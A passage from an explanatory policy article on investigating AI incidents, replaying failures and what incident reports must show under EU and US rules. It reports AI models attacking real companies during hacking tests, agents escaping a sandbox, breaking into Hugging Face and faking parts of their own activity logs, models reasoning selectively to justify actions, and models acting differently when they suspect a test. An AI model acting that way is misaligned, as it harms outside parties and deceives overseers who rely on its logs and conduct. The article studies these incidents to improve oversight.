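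A month earlier, Anthropic had assessed four other incidents in which its models broke into real systems during hacking tests. The models had been told that they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left it open. Anthropic replayed three of the incidents in depth, and the results differed:

- Mythos 5 behaved much the same when researchers made it clearer that the internet was real, and stood down only when the evidence was unambiguous.
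- Opus 4.7 already recognised that its target was a real company, but assumed that it was allowed to attack it. Clues that nobody had authorised the attack significantly reduced how often it went ahead.
- An internal research model had stopped its attack on realising that its surroundings were real. In most of the replays it carried on, so Anthropic concluded that the original decision to stop "may have been a lucky outcome".

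The third result shows how a near miss could mislead reviewers. A log of the original run would have shown a model that noticed its mistake and behaved well, and a company might have filed that log as proof that its training worked.

Anthropic also showed Mythos 5 each piece of evidence from its incident separately, without the hours of work that had come before. The model was then much more likely to interpret the evidence as coming from a real system. So it was able to understand the evidence, but something about being in the middle of the task affected how it interpreted it.

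### Searching for earlier cases

A replay cannot show whether a similar failure has happened before, so investigators also have to search logs, and what they find depends on what the search covers. Anthropic first scanned about 141,000 transcripts and disclosed three incidents in July 2026. The scan had missed a set of tests that also had internet access, and a fourth incident, from January, turned up among them in August.

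It then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A first scan picked out 9.2 million with signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. The search found the same four incidents and nothing else similar or worse. Finding all four is reassuring, but four is a small sample. A search that catches only half of such cases would still find all four about 6 per cent of the time. Investigators could plant a few hundred invented incidents in the logs and count how many the search detects.

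Dividing four incidents by 481 million transcripts would also give a misleading failure rate. The search was deliberately broad, and the great majority of those transcripts showed no sign of internet access. The relevant denominator is the number of runs in which a model had an exercise to solve and could reach a real network.

Public incident databases cover more than one company, so they may contain precedents that a company's own logs lack. They are much less useful for finding causes. Ezell and colleagues note that these databases rely on news reports and voluntary submissions, and generally lack activity logs and system details. They cite two accidents involving the same self-driving vehicle, one caused by unexpected braking and the other by a misidentified stop sign. A broad classification could list both as collisions with the same technical cause, so an investigator might mistake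 two different failures for one that recurred.

### Comparing versions of a model

Investigators can find out roughly when a weakness appeared by running earlier and later versions of a model through the same situation. In AISI's 100 scenarios, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra tried to deliver malicious code in 32 per cent of runs and its predecessor GPT-5.6 Sol in 7 per cent, while the older GPT-5.5 never did. Among Anthropic's models, the rate was 8 per cent for Opus 4.8, 60 per cent for Mythos 5, 1 per cent for Opus 5, 0.3 per cent for Mythos 5.1 and zero for Opus 5.5. Five models besides Mythos 5 tried this at least once, so the behaviour was not a quirk of one model or one company.

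Observing zero attacks doesn't show that a model's true rate is zero. Opus 5.5 had 300 runs, so even in these scenarios its true rate could be close to 1 per cent. GPT-5.5 had 500, but when it held back, its reasoning was mostly about practical obstacles rather than harm or the limits of the task, so it might attack more often where those obstacles are missing. Opus 4.8's rate may also be too low, because most of its runs hit a length limit before finishing.

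Rates from different tests are not comparable. In Anthropic's simulated version of one of its own incidents, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80 per cent of the time, and Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so about 30 per cent of the time. In AISI's tests, the rates for Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 were 1 per cent or less. Mythos 5 did worst in both sets of tests, but a company that quoted only AISI's figures could say this kind of behaviour was very rare, even though Anthropic itself found it in nearly a third of runs.

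Comparing versions also does not establish the cause. Developers change a model's data, training methods and size together, and a more capable model may simply be better at completing an attack that an older one would have attempted and abandoned.

### Tracing a failure to training

If a weakness appeared between two versions of a model, the training records may explain it. Investigators can search them for early examples of the behaviour and check whether it became more common during training. OpenAI found such a rise in one kind of misconduct before the Hugging Face break-in.

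Anthropic looked for the origin of what it calls biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence selectively to justify its actions. It examined models and training data back to the Claude 4 series and found no single root cause. Examples appeared in the records of reinforcement learning but did not become more frequent during training, which suggests to Anthropic that the training was not directly rewarding them.

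Järviniemi and colleagues suspect that training may have favoured models that reach whatever conclusion lets them finish the task, whether or not the evidence supports it. They had no access to the training records and call their evidence relatively indirect. Anthropic's flat rate counts against the simplest version of their idea. But an earlier stage of training could still have produced the habit, or training could have rewarded something broader, such as persistence, that leads to biased reasoning only in long and difficult tasks.

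The most direct test is to train two copies of the model, identical except that one is trained without the suspect data, and replay the incident with both. Training also involves chance, for example in the order of the examples, so engineers would ideally train several copies of each kind. Few companies would do this with their largest model, and a result from a smaller model may not apply to the largest.

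In a related experiment, Anthropic added training exercises designed to improve the model's conduct, and biased reasoning became less common on a test kept separate from training. This is good evidence that the exercises help, but weaker evidence about what caused the biased reasoning. For example, the pharmacy could train its chatbot to ask every customer about other medicines, and the bad advice would become rarer even though the fault lay in the program that shortened conversations.

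### What can make a replay misleading

Much of this work relies on the reasoning a model writes before it acts, but that reasoning may omit or misrepresent what led to the action. In July, Anthropic said publicly that its models appeared to have attacked real targets because they believed the targets were simulated. In September, it wrote that it should have been more cautious, because its only evidence for those beliefs was the models' own statements. Its researchers had found, among other things, that Mythos 5 was more willing to admit possible harm when told that no outside observer would see its answer.

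Investigators can rely less on these statements and more on what a model does when they change its situation. In AISI's strongest result, for example, Mythos 5 said different things as the clarifications accumulated, but its rate of attack stayed the same.

Models may also notice that a replay is artificial, which can distort the failure rate in either direction. A model that believes it is in a simulation may attack more freely than it would in reality. In 89 per cent of AISI's scenario runs, GPT-6 Astra wrote in its reasoning that the results of its actions were fabricated, so its rate of 32 per cent is hard to interpret. A model that suspects its conduct is being tested may instead behave unusually well. Mythos 5 considered that possibility in only 2 per cent of runs, but Anthropic's newer models considered it much more often.

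This is why AISI and Anthropic disagree about the newer models. XenoSpectrum reports that Anthropic thinks better training may have contributed to their lower rates, while AISI cannot rule out that the models were cautious because they recognised a test. The published figures are consistent with both. Even so, a model's remark that it is in a simulation is a poor excuse for what it did, because models also make such remarks during real work. AISI's researchers cite an OpenAI finding that they appeared in 0.76 per cent of the company's internal traffic.

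Finally, Ezell and colleagues write that reconstructing an incident may require the same model version, software environment and settings, such as the random seed. Once a developer has withdrawn a model, as OpenAI had with the main model in the Hugging Face break-in, outsiders depend on the developer to make it available again. Replaying the incident with a successor would show whether the situation is still dangerous, but not how often the original model would have failed in it.

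The record of a conversation may be deleted while the model is still available. Ezell and colleagues reported in 2025 that Anthropic kept inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and that Anthropic and OpenAI had agreed with some business customers to store nothing. If the pharmacy had such an agreement and kept no logs of its own, its investigators would have to reconstruct the customer's question from her memory, and changing a few words might alter the failure rate.

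## What should an AI incident review have to show?

A replay needs the original model and a record of its inputs, and a company may keep neither unless a law requires it. Most incident reporting laws only set out which events a company must report to the authorities, and how soon.

### What the law requires

Article 73 of the EU AI Act requires providers of AI systems that the Act classes as high-risk, such as hiring software, to report any "serious incident". The Act defines this as an incident that leads to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of fundamental rights obligations, or serious harm to property or the environment. Sidhu and colleagues note that this definition leaves out near misses.

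Developers of the most powerful general-purpose models have a separate duty to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office. They can sign the EU's code of practice to help show that they comply. Signatories agree to include a root cause analysis in their reports, along with any related patterns in their monitoring data, such as near misses.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to report a "critical safety incident" to the state. New York's RAISE Act uses the same definition and takes effect in January 2027.

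| Rule | What triggers a report | Near misses | Causes | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU Article 73 | The four kinds of serious harm | Not covered | The likely cause at first, root causes in the final report | 2, 10 or 15 days, depending on the harm |
| EU code of practice | Serious incidents involving the most powerful models | Only as data related to a reported incident | Root cause analysis | 2 to 15 days |
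| California SB 53 | Death or injury from tampering with a model or losing control of it; catastrophic harm; some deception of the developer by a model | Only the deception | A short description of the incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
| New York RAISE Act | As in California | As in California | As in California | 72 hours |

Only the European rules require companies to analyse causes, and a company could answer the first question about the likely cause with "an edge case". Sidhu and colleagues warn that open-ended questions with little guidance may produce uninformative reports unless a formal investigation follows.

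### An incident below the threshold

SB 53 did not require OpenAI to report its agents' break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026. An official from the Governor's Office of Emergency Services, which receives the reports, told a state hearing on 10 August that the break-in "did not meet the threshold", according to the San Francisco news site Mission Local.

Nobody had died or been injured. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* adds that SB 53 excludes the kind of safety evaluation OpenAI was running. However, the law's clause on deception excludes evaluations designed to elicit deception, and OpenAI had designed its test to measure hacking. A lawyer could therefore argue that the exclusion does not cover the agents' faking of parts of their own activity logs. Even then, OpenAI would have had to report the deception only if it had materially increased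 the risk of a catastrophe, and the company would have been the first to judge whether it had.

The emergency office told Mission Local that the law was not meant to cover every cybersecurity incident at an AI company. That is reasonable for an office that handles emergencies, but a threshold based on harm makes failures look rarer than they are. If one escape in 50 injures somebody, the office will on average receive its first report at the 50th escape, and the company that files it can truthfully say that the state has no record of an earlier case. KQED also points out that reporting an incident to the state does not make it public, so other developers looking for precedents may not find it.

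In Europe, OpenAI did notify the AI Office. *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) reports that the office judged the disclosure insufficient and opened an investigation. According to the paper, it remains unclear whether OpenAI had to report the break-in, because it arguably fits none of the AI Act's four categories of serious incident. The European Commission has said that serious incidents include cybersecurity breaches, but its guidance is not binding.

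OpenAI has since asked California to strengthen SB 53. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*, the company wants better cybersecurity protections throughout a model's development.

### What GovAI and METR propose

GovAI, a research organisation that studies AI policy, published seven recommendations in September 2026. GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* advises policymakers to:

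1. Require companies to report near misses.
2. Include incidents that models cause during training, testing and internal use.
3. Require independent investigations of sufficiently serious incidents and near misses.
4. Require more reliable ways to tell whose agent did something.
5. Specify which data developers must preserve.
6. Try out "safe harbour" arrangements, which would give companies some legal protection for candid, early reports.
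7. Make developers plan how to fix failures, check that they have done so, and share the lessons across the industry.

Several of these would make claims of rarity easier to check, though none is specifically about such claims. Investigators would have more precedents to search if companies reported near misses and failures in testing. Better identification of agents would also help, because a company can't count a failure that it doesn't know its own model caused. For example, Hugging Face had detected and stopped the July intrusion days before OpenAI connected it to its own test.

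METR's proposal focuses on causes. According to The Decoder, METR wants companies to systematically log their agents' misbehaviour and investigate the most serious cases in depth, with independent researchers leading or at least reviewing the work. The investigators would establish which models and safeguards were involved, how the agent's reasoning developed, and whether it tried to deceive anyone. They would also ask whether particular training runs had reinforced the behaviour, and whether the developer's planned fix would address the cause.

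METR also wants investigators to find out whether the agent would have done something worse in other circumstances. A company that calls its incident isolated has usually looked only at what happened. An agent that stole a password might also have deleted a database in a different situation, and that would affect how investigators define the class of failures.

METR asks that researchers investigating an incident be able to run every model involved, read complete transcripts or reconstruct the incident, interview staff, and search the training data for similar behaviour. It would also like them to test the effect of removing parts of that data. METR accepts that a full investigation could take weeks or months, and suggests publishing basic facts earlier from a narrower inquiry.

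Its own inquiry at OpenAI had far less access, and OpenAI had agreed to the scope in advance. Redwood Research, which took part, notes that the agents' compromise of OpenAI's own infrastructure continued after 13 July, when the period under investigation ended.

### An investigator with legal powers

Two researchers at the Institute for Law & AI, Mackenzie Arnold and Stephan Llerena, want Congress to create a federal investigator of AI incidents modelled on the NTSB. The investigator could compel companies to hand over documents and testimony, and could hire outside experts such as METR, according to Common Dreams' *'Urgency Is Real'*. It would open an investigation only when clear triggers were met, and would limit the investigation to the incident. One agency would have priority, so that a company would not face several technical inquiries at once.

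The NTSB is independent of the Department of Transportation, whose agencies write safety rules and impose fines. The NTSB does neither, so it has no earlier approval of its own to defend when it investigates a crash. Companies involved in an accident usually supply technical staff to help gather the facts, but the NTSB writes the analysis and decides the probable cause. Claimants can't use its conclusions in lawsuits for damages.

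An AI incident investigator with the same powers could examine a company without an invitation and choose which months to review, whereas METR depended on OpenAI's goodwill.

The comparison is weaker on speed. The NTSB took about 20 months to report on the crash in Tempe, and an AI company may replace a model several times in that period. Aircraft operators have to preserve wreckage. The equivalent for an AI incident would be the model, the software around it and the logs, so a preservation rule would have to cover all three from the first day.

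### Voluntary disclosure

Companies still largely decide for themselves when to disclose incidents that fall below the legal thresholds. Fischer and Presta describe how OpenAI discovered that one of its agents had breached a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, but waited a month before emailing the government at a general public inbox. OpenAI later apologised and said it should have shared preliminary findings before its internal investigation finished. Google took nearly two months to tell the public that its Gemini model had hacked three companies during an outside laboratory's test, and did so only when The Wall Street Journal asked for comment.

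A voluntary deadline might shorten these delays, but the company would still decide which events it covered and when the countdown began. Suppose OpenAI had promised in June 2026 to disclose any escape within 15 days. If the countdown began with the security alert on 27 June, the deadline would have been 12 July, while the agents were still attacking Hugging Face. If it began on 20 July, when OpenAI linked the break-in to its test, the deadline would have been 4 August. OpenAI announced the incident on 21 July, so it would have missed the first deadline and easily met the second.

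An early incident notice doesn't need to state a cause. In the first few days, a company can say what happened and who may be affected, but it will rarely have had time to search for precedents, so it has little basis for calling the incident "unprecedented".

### Testing a fix on more than one bus

In the United States, drivers must generally stop for a school bus that has stopped and extended its stop sign. The school district in Austin recorded 19 illegal passes by Waymo cars. Its attempt to help with the training failed, although more training examples might have been expected to solve the problem.

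Koopman's tentative explanation is that companies now use "end-to-end" machine learning, in which one system learns to turn sensor data into driving decisions. This lets engineers produce sophisticated behaviour with less design work. But if the system learns something bad, they may struggle to work out which training data would correct it.

A company therefore can't assume that adding examples has fixed the problem. It has to test the repair on more than a few staged buses. Suppose the old software illegally passed one stopped bus in 50. If the new software stopped for all 30 buses in a test, that would be weak evidence of a fix, because the old software would have done the same about 55 per cent of the time. With 150 buses, the old software would have stopped for all of them only about 5 per cent of the time.

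The tests also have to cover different situations. Koopman lists several that involve stop signs and schoolchildren:

- a stop sign extended from a bus, or folded back against it;
- a crossing guard's stop paddle held up, or hanging loosely at the guard's side;
- a student with a picture of a stop sign on a T-shirt or backpack.

Software that stopped for every red octagon would pass a test with only extended signs, but it would then block traffic beside parked buses. So the company needs to include cases in the test where the car should keep going. It should also use buses and streets that were not in the new training data, or the test may only show that the software has memorized them.

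### A review form

A company could be required to fill in a short form before calling an incident an "edge case" in its report. The form would record the reference class, the exposure, the search for precedents, the missing controls, the replay rate and the test of the fix.

Suppose a housing association uses an AI agent to sort tenants' repair requests into emergencies and routine jobs. One January evening a tenant writes that the boiler keeps going out and the whole family has headaches. The agent books a routine visit in nine days' time, and that night two people go to hospital with carbon monoxide poisoning. The agent's supplier drafts a report calling this "an unprecedented edge case", because the tenant had not mentioned gas, fumes or an alarm. The supplier then has to fill in the form:

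| What the report must state | The supplier's answer |
|---|---|
| **Reference class:** which failures count as similar, and why | Messages that describe signs of danger without naming the danger, because the agent could misjudge any of them for the same reason |
| **Exposure:** how often the situation arises | About 2,400 times a year. Staff found 12 such messages in a random sample of 3,000, out of 600,000 a year |
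| **Precedents:** where investigators looked, and how good the search was | A year of logs and complaints contained 290 such messages marked as routine. The search found 40 of 50 invented cases planted in the logs, so the true number is probably about 360 |
| **Missing controls:** what could have prevented the harm | The agent could not ask a follow-up question, no rule sent reports of illness to a person, and repair staff had no way to report a dangerous fault found on a routine visit |
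| **Replay rate:** how often the model fails in the same situation | It marked the tenant's message as routine in 130 of 200 runs (65 per cent) |
| **Test of the fix:** results on the original case and on the whole class | See below |

The supplier's first fix is a rule that treats any message about a boiler and headaches as an emergency. The agent then handles the original message correctly in all 200 runs. But the supplier also tries 300 other messages from the same class, such as one about a warm light switch that smells of fish, which can be a sign of overheating wiring. The old agent marked 45 of these as routine and the repaired one marks 41, so the rule has left the underlying weakness almost unchanged.

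A second fix lets the agent ask a question when a message mentions illness, heat or an odd smell, and pass doubtful cases to staff. Failures fall to three in 300. At that rate the agent would still misjudge about 24 messages a year, so the housing association has to decide whether to accept that or have staff read more messages.

In the finished report, the reviewers could still describe such messages as uncommon, since they make up 0.4 per cent of the total, but not call the failure unprecedented or blame it on the tenant's wording.

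The reference class is the easiest answer to manipulate. If the supplier had counted only messages about boilers and headaches, it might have found nine that year, with no earlier failure. Someone outside the company should therefore approve the class, ideally before the supplier searches its logs. The form can also support a company's claim that a failure was rare. The supplier would have good evidence for that claim if the agent had failed in two of 2,000 runs and a well-tested search had found no earlier case.

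### Objections to the form

Companies may object that these disclosures would reveal trade secrets. Competitors could use exposure figures to work out how many customers a product has, and a search of training data could reveal how a developer built its model. SB 53 already lets companies conceal sensitive information in their safety plans, according to San Francisco Public Press. Similarly, a company could give a regulator the full figures and publish only the rates. Arnold and Llerena would give certain confidential information legal protection. The objection is more serious for training data, which a developer may be more willing to show to a government investigator bound by secrecy rules than to a private research group.

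Security is a better reason to withhold details. An exact description of an input that defeats a safety filter would help others defeat it again. The company could send the description to the regulator and publish it after the fix has passed its test. The flaw may have no quick fix, however, so the regulator should set a date for reviewing whether the description still needs to be secret. In the meantime, the company could publish the failure rate without the input.

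Lawyers will worry more about self-incrimination, because a supplier that lists 290 precedents gives claimants evidence that the harm was foreseeable. In September 2026 a group called Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face break-in, alleging that it had violated California's computer-access law. OpenAI says the suit is without merit, as Liu (2026) reports in *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack*. At the hearing, held the day after the suit was filed, Senator Josh Hawley argued that developers should pay for damage their systems cause.

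Under US law, companies have no constitutional privilege against self-incrimination, although their employees do. In practice, a company might still avoid looking for precedents so that it has none to disclose. The form reduces the benefit of this because a company that hasn't searched is not allowed to call the failure an edge case. A safe harbour of the kind GovAI recommends would also help, provided it protected the company's analysis and not its logs. If it covered the logs too, a company could keep evidence out of court by reporting it.

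Running a short message 200 times is cheap, but replaying several days of an agent's work may be very expensive, and a small company that rents its model can't search the training data. The form would not require a replay or a search. A company that can't afford a replay could write that it does not know how often the failure occurs, and leave out the claim that it is rare.

The last objection is that authorities would receive more reports than they could read. Sidhu and colleagues recognise this problem, especially if officials review each report by hand, but also cite the argument that harms which look insignificant separately may be severe in total. The repair agent alone would produce about 360 near misses a year. If 1,000 suppliers had similar numbers and an official spent ten minutes on each report, the work would require about 35 full-time staff. Quarterly totals for each class of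 failure would reduce the number of reports to 4,000 a year if each supplier had one class. They would also be more useful to insurers estimating risk, one of the uses listed in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*. Officials could then require the full form for any incident that hurt someone, and for any class of near miss that was growing.
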